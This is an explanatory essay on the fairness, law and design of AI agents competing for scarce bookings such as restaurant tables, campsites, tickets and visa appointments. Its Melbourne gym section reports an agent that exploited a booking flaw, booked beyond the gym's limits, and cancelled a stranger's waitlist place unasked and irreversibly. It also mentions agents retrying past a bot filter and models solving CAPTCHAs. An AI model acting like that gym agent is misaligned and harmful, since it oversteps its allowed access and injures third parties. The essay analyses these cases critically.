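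Suppose a restaurant releases 20 tables at 7:00, 200 diners want one, and one of them sends an agent. She wants a single dinner and intends to turn up. If she had won a table by hand, someone else would also have missed out, so displacing another diner can't be wrong in itself. It is unfair that she is certain of a table when everyone else has a 9.5 percent chance. People have long asked friends to help them book, but without the agent she would need about 30 people clicking for her to reach even a 95 percent chance.

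If the restaurant expects people to click for themselves, she is taking unfair advantage of an otherwise fair race. This is a minor wrong, since she has broken no written rule and deceived nobody. It matters even less if the owner doesn't mind who gets the tables. If the owner does object, as Strauss did when he told the automated caller never to ring again, she should stop.

The duty of fair play forbids taking advantage of others' restraint, so it only partly explains what is wrong with sending an agent to book a table. A diner who sends one benefits from the restraint of those who have agents and choose not to use them. She also beats diners who have never heard of agents, but they aren't holding back, so she isn't free riding on them. Once agents take every table, the race is no longer fair, so she can't make it unfair by sending hers.

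A nurse who is asleep after a night shift has a better case for using an agent, as does a disabled diner who can't use the booking page quickly. The nurse has no chance of getting a table if she has to book by hand. Her shift justifies giving her the same chance as the others, about 10 percent, but if nobody else has an agent, hers guarantees her a table.

She could have a roughly equal chance if she set the agent to click about as fast as a person, as a friend booking for her would. That would be fair to the other diners while most of them book by hand. Once 20 faster agents are competing, a slowed agent gets her nothing, and she has no duty to keep it slow for the sake of people whose agents run at full speed.

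### "What if everyone did that?"

A diner who sends one agent passes the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. If all 200 diners sent equally fast agents, each would have a 10 percent chance and all would save time. So a practice can pass this test even though it can leave many people with no chance when only some do it.

The test gives the opposite answer if we describe her action as sending a faster agent than everyone else, because not everyone can do that. But by that reasoning, a football fan would be wrong to get to the box office before the other fans. The answer depends on how we describe the action, and the test gives no rule for choosing a description.

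It is more useful to ask what would happen if everyone who could do the same did it. If 20 of the 200 diners have agents and all 20 use them, the other 180 have no chance of a table, so the diner fails this version of the test. The nurse passes, because if 50 people who would otherwise have been asleep sent agents that clicked at human speed, 250 people would compete for the 20 tables and each would have an 8 percent chance.

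The diner's agent lowers each rival's chance of a table by less than half a percentage point, but these losses add up to 0.9 of a table, so it very probably keeps somebody else from getting one. She might reply that she isn't responsible for what others do, and that her own agent hardly matters because its effect on each rival is so small. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), however, that we shouldn't ignore small chances when they affect a great many people.

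Her excuse becomes stronger once there are more agents than tables. If 50 diners have agents, the 150 booking by hand already have no chance, so a fifty-first agent can't make things worse for them. Each of the 50 can also truthfully say that withdrawing would not help anyone who books by hand. But together the 50 have taken the 15 tables that those 150 people could otherwise have expected to get, on average.

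In Parfit's best-known example of this problem, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can notice the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause severe pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

This explains what the 50 diners do wrong together, but not what one of them should do alone. Unlike a torturer, who gives up nothing of value by stopping, a diner who withdraws gives up a 40 percent chance of a table, and that chance goes to the other agents' users. Her share of the responsibility is a good reason to support a rule that restrains all 50, but a much weaker reason to withdraw by herself.

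### Constant checking, spare tables and resale

Suppose someone wants a single table and has an agent check for cancellations every second for three weeks. Wind's questions about whom an agent acts for and how much one person acquires give no reason to object. But the agent makes 1.8 million checks, and a rival who checks by hand every ten minutes would beat it to a cancelled table only one time in 1,200.

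In his interview with Isaacs, Wind asks a third question that fits this case better, which is whether people are using automation as assistance or to get around the rules of equitable access. An agent that checks every ten minutes overnight assists its user, because it does what she could do if she were awake. One that checks every second does something no person could, and it leaves almost nothing for people who check by hand. First-come-first-served doesn't explicitly forbid this, so whether it counts as getting around the rules depends on what first-come-first-served is meant to achieve.

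Even if first-come-first-served is no longer a valid way to allocate tables, the restaurant still has to handle the agent's requests. The user may not know how often her agent checks for a table, so she should limit how often it can check before it starts and make sure it stops once she has a table.

Suppose a diner's agent takes four of the 20 tables in case her friends want to eat at different times, and she gives three back the day before. Everyone else's chance of getting a table at the release falls to 8 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if she had taken one. If five diners did this, they would hold all 20 tables until the day before. The returned tables go to whoever is checking at the time, who may well be someone else with an agent.

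An unfair release doesn't entitle her to four tables. The harm is much smaller if she returns the spares within minutes, while the people who missed out are still looking. Wind points out that someone holding 200 places in a physical queue for a reseller would be noticed immediately, but can go largely unnoticed online.

A person who books a table to resell it doesn't plan to use it. She could argue that the buyer probably wants it more than whoever would otherwise have won it, and that nobody had a fair chance in a void release anyway. But if nobody had a fair chance, she has no better claim to the table than the people who now have to pay her for it. At a public campground that keeps its fee low on purpose, she also charges campers for the benefit of that low fee.

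If the allocator permits resale, the objection largely disappears, because everyone knows the places are for sale. A diner who falls ill and passes her table on for what she paid is also in a different position from someone who books in order to resell, because she meant to use the table.

### Sending an agent because others have one

The camper who keeps losing to agents might call it self-defence to send her own. Self-defence is normally directed at the attacker, and whether her agent's effect is too depends on how many other agents there are.

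If ten of the other 199 campers have agents, she can protect herself against them by sending her own, which guarantees her a place. The ten agents' users still get theirs, so her gain comes entirely from the 189 people booking by hand, whose chances fall from 5.3 to 4.8 percent.

Once 20 others have agents, her agent competes only with theirs, and each of the 21 users has a 95 percent chance of getting a place. Self-defence therefore becomes a good justification when agents take every place, but that is also the point at which the release is most clearly void.

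The camper can't see how many agents there are. Losing several times is weak evidence that there are many, because most campers lose even when everyone books by hand. She can ask the campground what it knows before she sends an agent, although it may not know either. The excuse covers only one agent making one attempt, because that is enough to restore her chance.

### The Melbourne gym

An AI agent cancelled a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list, and we don't need a theory of queues to see why that was wrong. Australia's ABC News broke the story on 10 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, a man called Andrew had asked his agent to book a popular class. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026)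 places the gym in Melbourne.

The agent found a security flaw in the booking software and used it to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the first person's place as a test, and that he was now third. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't, so that person would have to rejoin at the back.

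Booking too far ahead broke the gym's rule and took places from members who were waiting for the permitted date, though nobody can say which members would have got them. The cancellation hurt one particular person, who lost a place on the list that the gym had already recorded. Andrew and everyone else behind that person moved up only one position.

The cancellation would have been wrong even if agents had been taking every class for months. Andrew could have asked the gym to replace an unfair list, but he had no right to reorder it himself, just as the latecomer had no right to take the last load of firewood. Andrew's agent took away a place somebody already had, while a diner who sends one agent to a 7:00 release is competing for a table nobody has yet.

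Accounts differ on whether the cancellation came before or after Andrew asked to move up. The Next Web says before, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, says after. The order affects how much blame Andrew deserves, though the stranger was wronged either way. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had in effect pointed the agent at the problem, because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump to first place.

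Information Age also reports that some readers doubted Andrew's story because he works for a company that sells AI products. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told the magazine that the latest models from leading developers would usually refuse to do this.

Andrew had the agent report the flaw to the software company. That could prevent a repeat, but it didn't put the stranger back on the list, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had contacted the stranger. Andrew could also have told the gym what had happened and asked it to restore the stranger's place.

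A user can reduce the risk beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends that people review and approve what their agents do, particularly when other users may be affected. The journalist Graham Barlow now tells every agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. That instruction would have ruled out both of the agent's actions at the gym, but it would not have slowed down an agent at a 7:00 release, since any user can click "book".

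### What developers tell their models

AI developers also publish rules for how their models should treat people other than the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does without being asked, and treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm it helps someone else cause. It also wants Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm is and how many people it affects.

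By these standards, the gym cancellation was clearly wrong. It affected only one person and one class, but the agent caused the harm directly and couldn't reverse it, and according to The Next Web, nobody had asked for the cancellation.

The constitution's guidance on helpfulness and harm has no rule about lawful competition for scarce goods. Anthropic wants Claude to take care when helping with things that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society", which might cover using a very fast agent to book restaurant tables. It also says that Claude, when negotiating for a user, should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. By analogy, a booking agent may try to get a table ahead of other people. However, the other party in a negotiation can refuse a bad deal, while a person booking by hand doesn't know the agent is there.

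Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices. Anthropic uses the exercise mainly to weigh the few users who might misuse an answer against the many who wouldn't, but it could also apply to requests that are harmless one at a time. If a company's model books for 50 of the 200 diners, its policy can have a significant effect even though each diner's agent may make little difference.

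OpenAI revised the rules for its models on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that models should also attend to the circumstances of the people affected and follow relevant social norms. The rule about social norms gives limited guidance on booking races, because people don't yet agree on whether an agent may take part in one.

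Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example OpenAI gives in the new version, in which a user tells the model to get a $150 flight change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. By the same reasoning, an agent told to get a campsite by any means shouldn't claim that its user is disabled to book an accessible one.

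The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that OpenAI has made controlling side effects a rule that users can explicitly override. The model should still not get around restrictions by delegating the task or acting indirectly. But a rule about side effects would hardly cover a booking race anyway, because when an agent takes the last table, the next diner's loss is part of getting the table, not a side effect of it.

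None of these accounts of the new Model Spec mentions a rule on lawful competition for scarce goods. Developers have good reason to be cautious about writing one, because an assistant that refused to take anything another person wanted couldn't shop for its user. They could still tell their agents to make one attempt per user, check at a moderate rate and stop if the allocator objects. This would prevent much of the harm from constant checking and from holding spare tables. But if only one developer did this, its users would lose to a rival's faster agents.

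## What laws and booking platforms forbid

Lawmakers can restrain every user at once, which no single developer can do. Since 2016 they have passed several laws on online booking and resale, and booking platforms have added their own terms. Some of these rules forbid using a program, while others forbid getting around a purchase limit, buying in bulk, or reselling. A diner whose agent books one table for her own dinner is only using a program, so most of the rules don't apply to her.

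### The BOTS Act

The main American law is the federal *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, known as the BOTS Act. It forbids circumventing technological controls that ticket sellers use to enforce posted purchasing limits or to "maintain the integrity of posted online ticket purchasing order rules". It also forbids people from selling tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it.

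Someone could commit the first offence without buying in bulk or reselling, for example by tricking a website into moving her to the front of its online queue to buy a single ticket. But the Act covers only concerts, plays, sporting events and similar scheduled activities, in venues that hold more than 200 people. It doesn't cover restaurant tables or, on any ordinary reading, campsites.

The version of the *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016* that the US House of Representatives passed would have targeted the makers of bots by banning the sale of software designed primarily to get round purchase limits. That would have suited the fixed scripts of the time, but it would hardly have reached a general AI agent that can book concert tickets, because such an agent also does other tasks, such as answering email.

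### From automated software to hired workers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. In its first cases under the Act, the FTC (2021) accused three New York brokers of using automated software to buy tens of thousands of tickets. The brokers settled for penalties of more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

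Some later cases depend much less on software. The FTC alleged that the broker Elite Events employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets through accounts with invented names. The firm settled in 2026 for a $10.7 million penalty, of which it had to pay $300,000. In October 2026, the FTC sued REPS & Company, whose workers, mostly in the Philippines, allegedly ran thousands of accounts. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits*, the firm bought more than 18.5 million tickets and made at least $120.8 million by reselling them, or about $6.50 per ticket.

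The FTC's complaints give these figures for single concerts:

| Broker | Performer | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group | Taylor Swift | 49 | 273 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Key Investment Group | Bruce Springsteen | 277 | 1,530 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Elite Events | Metallica | 75 | 277 | 3.7 | 6 |
| REPS & Company | Beyoncé | About 1,300 | 7,624 | 5.9 | Not stated |

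For the Swift and Metallica concerts, the average account stayed within the ticket limit. To the seller, these accounts would have looked like dozens of law-abiding fans, and only the link between them showed that one firm was using them all.

Key Investment Group argued that the BOTS Act didn't apply to it because it used no bots. The Act's name gave this argument some support, and so did the FTC, which tells businesses in its guidance that the law "outlaws the use of computer software like bots". In court, however, the FTC pointed out that the word "bot" doesn't appear in the Act's operative text.

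In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the judge in the US District Court for the District of Maryland agreed, because the Act applies to "any person" and people working together can do the same harm as a program. The broker also argued that Ticketmaster, the seller, had condoned its behaviour, but the judge replied that the Act applies however vigorously a seller enforces its policies. The judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and so assumed that the FTC's allegations were true.

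Two senators, one of whom had drafted the law, told the court that the root problem was broader than bots. They wrote that scalpers "did not play by the rules" and had enriched themselves at the expense of ordinary consumers. On this view, the procedure is sound and some people are exploiting it.

### The case against Ticketmaster

In September 2025, the FTC and seven states also sued the ticket seller Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, accusing them of letting brokers bypass ticket limits with automated software and multiple accounts. Ticketmaster charges fees on both the first sale and the resale, and Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026) puts its resale fees from 2019 to 2024 at $3.7 billion. The FTC cites internal messages as evidence that executives deliberately avoided stronger measures against bots, according to Houghton's *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale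 Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026).

Ticketmaster replies that it does enforce its limits and isn't liable for what brokers do. On 28 September 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the case. In November, the FTC and the states asked the court to strike out 10 of the company's 12 defences. The trial is unlikely to start before April 2028, the date the FTC has proposed.

The FTC is therefore accusing Ticketmaster of much the same tolerance that Key Investment Group offered as its excuse. The FTC can consistently pursue both companies, because a platform's tolerance of a violation doesn't make it legal. The Ticketmaster suit goes further than the cases against brokers, since it would make the company that runs a sale partly responsible for who gets the tickets. But the FTC's complaint is that Ticketmaster didn't enforce its own limits. If every fan had kept to the limit, this part of the suit would have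 no basis, even if the fastest agents had still taken every seat.

### A fan with one ticket

All the brokers in these cases bought tickets to resell. A fan whose agent buys one ticket for her own use is a much less likely target, but she could still violate the BOTS Act. Suppose her agent gets past a test that a concert site uses to keep programs out of its online queue. If the test enforces the site's posted rules about the order of buying, she may have broken the law. The law firm Kelley Drye notes that a control like this test doesn't have to be particularly robust for the Act to apply.

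A fan who gave her agent a one-sentence instruction could still have a defence against a fine, because civil penalties require actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances, and she may not know how the agent got into the queue. It is also unclear what counts as circumvention. Kawale's agent, for example, did not break the Indian railway's filter but did not respect it either, since it kept trying until the filter let it through.

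If the site has no such control, the Act doesn't forbid her agent to be faster than everyone else.

The European Union's rule is narrower. Since May 2022, its list of unfair commercial practices has included a trader reselling event tickets to consumers after using automated means to get round purchase limits or other buying rules. The fan meets at most two of these four conditions (being a trader, using automation, evading a rule and reselling). A broker whose staff did everything by hand might also escape the EU rule, whereas the American court's reading of "any person" prevents that under the American law.

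### Restaurant tables in New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act* (2024) bars websites and apps from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1,000, and each day counts as a separate violation for each restaurant. A site that listed 20 restaurants without agreements for 30 days could owe up to $600,000.

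When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2024, she promised to end a "predatory black market" and give everyone a chance at a table, Spectrum News 13 (2024) reported. The law doesn't mention software, although the New York State Restaurant Association (NYSRA) blamed a flood of predatory software. A diner whose agent checks Resy 4,800 times a day therefore doesn't contribute to what the law forbids. A scalper who sells reservations through an unauthorised site does, even if he books them by hand.

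New York's law bans selling a restaurant reservation without the restaurant's consent. Restaurants and authorised sites can still charge whatever they like for reservations, as Weiss (2025) points out in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations*. The law therefore mainly protects the restaurant's control over its tables. This fits the idea that an allocator may choose how to hand out a good, but it doesn't improve the chances of diners who can't afford to pay if the restaurant itself sells to the highest bidder.

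Illinois brought in nearly the same ban on 1 January 2026. The *Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act* also allows restaurants, and anyone who paid a fee for an unauthorised reservation, to sue for damages up to the total fees the service collected. A diner who lost a table to a scalper can't sue, because she paid no fee. A law that gave her a claim would be hard to write, since she usually can't be identified.

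The diner with one agent and one table breaks neither law. It is less clear whether the company that provides her agent does. Both laws define a reservation service to include any internet service that "arranges for" a booking, as her agent does, but they forbid only listing, advertising, promoting and selling reservations. An agent that books a table in its user's name at her request doesn't obviously do any of these, though a company that charged $50 for each table it secured would come closer to selling reservations.

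The user could get into trouble if she changed her mind about dinner and offered the reservation on a resale site. Both laws also penalise anyone who "causes another person to violate" them. Neither defines the phrase, but it might cover someone who gives an unauthorised site a reservation to sell.

### Amazon and the agent that logs in as its user

Companies that want to keep agents out altogether have tried using anti-hacking laws. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon said the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and that Perplexity had ignored requests to stop. In March 2026, a district judge barred the assistant from the site. The judge found that Perplexity had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, because Amazon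 hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. The Indian Express reported in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that this was the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and the judges held that the customer had accessed Amazon's site with the assistant's help. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's argument could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent.

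The decision depends heavily on how this assistant works. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's computer then contacts Amazon, so Perplexity never communicates with Amazon's servers directly. The judges left open whether a company would be liable if its own servers did so, or if its agent acted with greater autonomy.

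Instinct, the agent that the Israeli investor sent to the restaurant-booking platform Resy, runs on a cloud computer rather than its user's, so a court could distinguish it from Perplexity's assistant. The legal risk would fall mainly on the company that runs the agent.

A website might also try to bring its claim against the customer if she is the one who accesses the site. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this possibility in comments on McCarthy's article. The website would have to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which one diner's search for a table would rarely cause. But the judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant and left its ruling in place.

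### What the platforms' terms add

Terms of service are therefore the rules a diner with an agent is most likely to break. Resy's ban on outside bots applied to the investor even though he wanted only one table and meant to eat there. But Resy and OpenTable accept automation from AI services they have approved.

This distinction can protect people who book by hand, if the approved services make their users confirm each booking. But the platforms also have a commercial interest in deciding which AI companies can reach their diners, and banning the rest would serve that interest even if tables were plentiful. The heads of both companies welcomed New York's law, which also requires unauthorised services to ask for permission.

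A diner who breaks a platform's terms can lose her account, and the platform could in principle sue her for breach of contract. She hasn't committed a crime, but she still has a duty of fair play if other diners follow the terms. If her agent phones a restaurant directly, she may not have agreed to any terms, in which case the owner's wishes are the only constraint on her.

| Rule | What it forbids | A diner whose agent books one table for her |
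|---|---|---|
| BOTS Act | Getting round controls on ticket limits or buying order, and selling the tickets | Breaks no rule, because a table isn't an event ticket |
| European Union rule | Traders reselling tickets they bought by evading buying rules automatically | Breaks no rule |
| New York and Illinois laws | Offering tables online without the restaurant's agreement | Breaks no rule if she keeps the table |
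| US anti-hacking law | Accessing a computer without authorisation | Unlikely to be liable, but the Amazon ruling doesn't settle it |
| Resy's terms | Outside bots | Breaks the terms and can lose her account |

### Protecting the race or changing it

The ticket and reservation laws all rest on the assumption that the sale would be fair if people stopped abusing it. The BOTS Act protects whatever limits and order a seller has posted. Under New York's law, a restaurant can still release its tables at noon to whoever clicks first, and diners whose agents take every table comply with the law as long as they turn up to eat.

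The FTC notes in its guidance that internet sales ended the "sleeping-on-the-sidewalk ritual". A posted limit of six tickets replaces part of the restraint that the ritual imposed by capping how many one person can buy, but it doesn't keep people's chances of being early roughly equal.

Platform terms go a little further than laws. If a site admits only approved services and requires their users to confirm each booking, tables still go to whoever is first, but a person has to be awake to confirm.

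In Britain, long waits for driving tests had created a trade in early slots. In November 2025, the government announced that only learners would be able to book their car tests, which instructors could previously do for them, and that learners could change a booking no more than twice. These rules stop other people from booking for a learner and make it harder to hold a slot for someone else. They don't necessarily stop a learner from using her own AI agent. If an agent is only a tool, as the American judges thought, a learner who sends one at 6 a.m. has booked the test herself.

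## Ways to restore the cost or replace the rule

Driving test slots still go to whoever asks first, so a learner can send an agent to book one at 6 a.m. To change who gets the slots, the allocator has to change how booking works. It can make booking laborious again, stop rewarding speed, limit each person to one entry, or choose winners by something other than order of arrival. Each of these changes hurts some people who did reasonably well under the old system.

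### Puzzles for humans and booking in person

The most familiar way to bring back human effort is a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A camper has to type distorted letters, drag a jigsaw piece into place or click pictures in a certain order before booking. If programs couldn't pass the test, every booking would again need someone awake at a screen.

AI agents can now solve many click-and-drag web puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of these puzzles, using simulated web pages. On plain pages, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 percent on average, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70 percent, while the weakest model solved fewer than 10 percent. Even the best model solved only about 56 percent of the puzzles that involved clicking icons in order. The agents did worse when the researchers cluttered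 the page, made the puzzles harder or checked whether the clicks and drags fitted the answer.

An agent's failures on these puzzles protect a booking site less than they seem to, because the agent can often try again. If it solves nine puzzles in ten and its attempts are independent, it gets through within three tries 99.9 percent of the time. A failed try takes a few seconds, which could matter at 7:00, but people also take several seconds to solve a puzzle.

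The puzzles also block some legitimate users. W3C's *Introduction to "Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA"*, from the organisation that sets web standards, warns that most such tests keep out people who are blind, deaf or hard of hearing, or who have low vision or dyslexia. Some of these people would have gained most from an agent. Scalpers can also pay to get past the puzzles, because some services pay real people to solve them, according to Queue-it's *The Proof-of-Work challenge*.

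Booking in person is much harder to automate. A counter at the campground would again put a natural limit on the effort of taking part, but people who live far away would lose out, and the lawyer could pay someone to stand in line. A counter may suit a town's swimming lessons, since the families live nearby, but it would hardly suit a national park. Booking by telephone, which some restaurant owners prefer, spares people the journey but doesn't keep out agents that can make calls.

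Combining online and in-person booking can fail too. Hakimov and colleagues consider giving cancelled appointments only to people who line up at the office. That would stop scalpers from rebooking a cancelled slot in a customer's name. But scalpers could still book future slots online faster than anyone else and sell this service to people who hate standing in line.

### Making the computer work

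An allocator can also require a computer to do some work before accepting its request. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed this for email. The sender's computer would have to solve a mathematical problem tied to each message, and the recipient's computer would discard any message without a correct answer.

The problem must take noticeable effort to solve, say ten seconds, but almost none to check. Solving a thousand problems must also take about a thousand times as long as solving one. Dwork and Naor's simplest example is to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a very large prime. Finding the number takes many steps, while checking it takes one multiplication. They intended the method for any shared resource, and some versions include a secret shortcut that lets the resource's manager admit chosen users with little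 computation.

Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the problems would have to be in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). A spammer could run a computer for about a dollar a day and might earn up to a tenth of a cent per message. To make spam unprofitable, each problem would have to take about 43 seconds, which would limit a computer to 2,000 messages a day. Spammers could also hijack other people's computers, and if they controlled a million, each problem would have to take nearly six minutes to keep spam to 1 percent of email. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, but some people sent far more, and problems this hard would have stopped them.

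Computers also differ in speed. A calculation that took ten seconds on a fast desktop in 2004 could take an hour or more on a handheld device. Later calculations that depended on memory narrowed the gap to a factor of about four, but people with old phones would still wait longest.

The method works even less well for the 7:00 release because a campsite is worth much more than a spam message. If computing costs a dollar a day, 43 seconds of it costs a twentieth of a cent, so someone could enter 1,000 times under different names for 50 cents. A 10 percent chance at a campsite is worth $6, and for each extra entry to cost that much, the problem would have to take a computer six days to solve.

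Requiring a computer to do some computation before each check is more useful when people compete by repeatedly refreshing a page, because a single check is worth very little. An agent that checks every second makes 86,400 checks a day. If each check required 43 seconds of computation, one computer could make about 2,000. A camper who checked 20 times by hand would spend about 14 minutes waiting for her computer. The requirement protects the website and slows the fastest agents, but it doesn't restore human effort, since the computer can work while its owner sleeps.

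Queue-it, a Danish company that runs online waiting rooms, sells a version of this test. It reports that about 11 percent of visitors failed the test in a concert sale in October 2019, and that it blocked 39 percent of users in an airline ticket sale the following January. The company counts the visitors who failed at the concert sale as bots, but the failure rate alone can't distinguish bots from people with old phones or unusual browsers.

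### A random place in the waiting room

If agents win because they are fast, the allocator can stop rewarding speed. The ticket seller Skiddle describes one way to do this in *Why am I given a random queue position?* Its waiting room usually opens 15 to 60 minutes before a sale, and everyone who joins during that time receives a random place in the queue. Someone who arrives in the last minute therefore has the same chance as someone who came at the start.

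Skiddle gives several reasons for abandoning the order of arrival. Bots can join in less than a tenth of a second. Email services may take half an hour to deliver the link to everyone, and a delay of one second can push a customer back to position 10,000 or beyond. The company admits that some customers who arrive early expect to be at the front, but their complaint is weak if arriving early deserves little reward. The bus driver has a stronger complaint. A long window is easier for her than an exact moment, but she may still be unable to join without an agent at any time in that hour.

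*Waiting Room*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, recommends assigning places in the queue at random for short sales with heavy demand. A customer who knows that thousands of people are ahead of her will probably leave, but she has a reason to stay if she might still get a good place. Once traffic returns to normal, Cloudflare considers order of arrival more suitable because people can see roughly how long they will wait. Queue-it's *Bot & abuse management* recommends combining random places with order of arrival.

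Skiddle says it has seen far fewer attempts to get round its system since bots lost the benefit of speed. But someone who joins the waiting room ten times still gets ten random places, so bots can gain an advantage by joining many times. They can also use their speed once they are past the waiting room. According to Cloudflare's *Banish bots from your Waiting Room* (2025), bots that got through a waiting room alongside people then beat them to the goods.

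Suppose 40 of the 200 campers have agents, and the campground admits 50 people at random to compete for its 20 places. On average, ten of the 50 have agents and get a place each, leaving ten places for the other 40 people. A camper with an agent therefore has a 25 percent chance of a place, and a camper without one has about a 6 percent chance. The campground can prevent this by admitting only 20 people and holding a place for each of them while they choose and pay. Everyone in the waiting room then has a 10 percent chance, however quickly they click.

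### A draw at the end of the day

A waiting room still requires people, or their agents, to turn up at a certain time. Batch booking mostly removes this requirement. The allocator collects applications over a period such as a day, then gives every applicant a slot if there are enough and draws lots if there aren't. Cancelled slots go into the next draw.

Hakimov and colleagues designed this system after the German Foreign Office asked for help with visa appointments at its consulates. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) reports that asylum seekers sometimes paid scalpers up to $500 for an appointment. The Foreign Office had tried delaying the return of cancelled slots, adding more slots, outsourcing the service and allocating some appointments by email, but scalpers remained active.

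Hakimov and colleagues compare batch booking with ordinary online first-come-first-served booking, which they call the immediate system. In their model, a scalper pays a fixed cost to enter the market and sets a price. Each person who wants a slot then decides whether to pay him or apply directly. Under the immediate system, he takes every slot before anyone else can, so people can only get one by paying him. Under batch booking, a customer's application goes into the same draw whether she or the scalper sends it, so her chance is the same either way and she has no reason to pay him.

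The scalper could threaten to flood the draw with thousands of false applications if nobody buys from him, which would make it worthwhile for one person to pay him not to. This is possible in the model, but the income from a single sale would rarely cover his costs.

They tested the two systems at the Technical University of Berlin with 240 participants in groups of six. One member of each group played the scalper and the other five played people seeking appointments. Every round had four slots, and either three or all five of the seekers wanted one. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to each seeker, and only that seeker knew how much. The scalper could stay out or pay 150 points to enter and then set a price between 15 and 85 points. Each group played 40 rounds, in blocks of five under the same conditions, and participants received two cents per point for one randomly chosen block.

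The table shows results from the second time each group faced each set of conditions in the 2019 version of the study. Because at most four of five seekers can get a slot, Hakimov and colleagues scaled up the seekers' earnings in those rounds to make them comparable with the others.

| Booking system | Seekers for four slots | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' average profit per round | Seekers' average earnings per round |
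|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5 | 79% | 23 points | 37 points |
| Immediate | 3 | 47% | −20 points | 55 points |
| Batch | 5 | 20.5% | −23 points | 69 points |
| Batch | 3 | 7.5% | −10 points | 74 points |

Scalping was profitable only under immediate booking when slots were scarce, and even then it earned less than the 70 points the model predicted, partly because seekers refused to buy about a quarter of the time when a slot was worth more to them than its price. Some may have been boycotting the scalper, while others may have hoped he would leave a slot free. But under immediate booking with five seekers, scalpers who entered booked all four slots more than nine times out of ten.

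With five seekers, batch booking and first-come-first-served booking both filled about 90 percent of the slots. Scalpers tended to get slots to people who valued them more, because those people were more willing to pay, and a draw loses this sorting. But scalpers kept much of the benefit, so the seekers were better off with the draw.

Every group in the experiment used the immediate system before the batch system, so some of the difference in results could come from practice. However, the groups went through the sequence twice, and scalpers returned when immediate booking came back, which is hard to explain by practice alone.

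Batch booking works against agents for the same reason it works against scalpers. If the campground collects names all day and draws 20 of 200 in the evening, each camper has a 10 percent chance, whether she applies through an agent at dawn or by hand after work. Economists have proposed similar batches to end the speed races on stock exchanges. The campground could also hold an hourly draw for cancelled sites. Someone who applied once an hour would then have the same chance as an agent that checked every second, and a site would go unclaimed for at most an hour.

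Switching to a draw hurts people who used to get a place by being quick and people who can't wait for an answer. A traveller who needs a bed tonight can't use a draw that takes place tomorrow. A campsite draw also attracts more applicants, including people who barely want to camp, because entering takes so little effort.

### Why a lottery has to know who has entered

A draw is even easier to abuse than a race if one person can enter many times, because the agent submitting the entries doesn't need to be fast. Suppose one camper enters 200 times and the other 199 enter once each. He has 200 of the 399 entries and wins about ten of the 20 places on average. Everyone else's chance of a place falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

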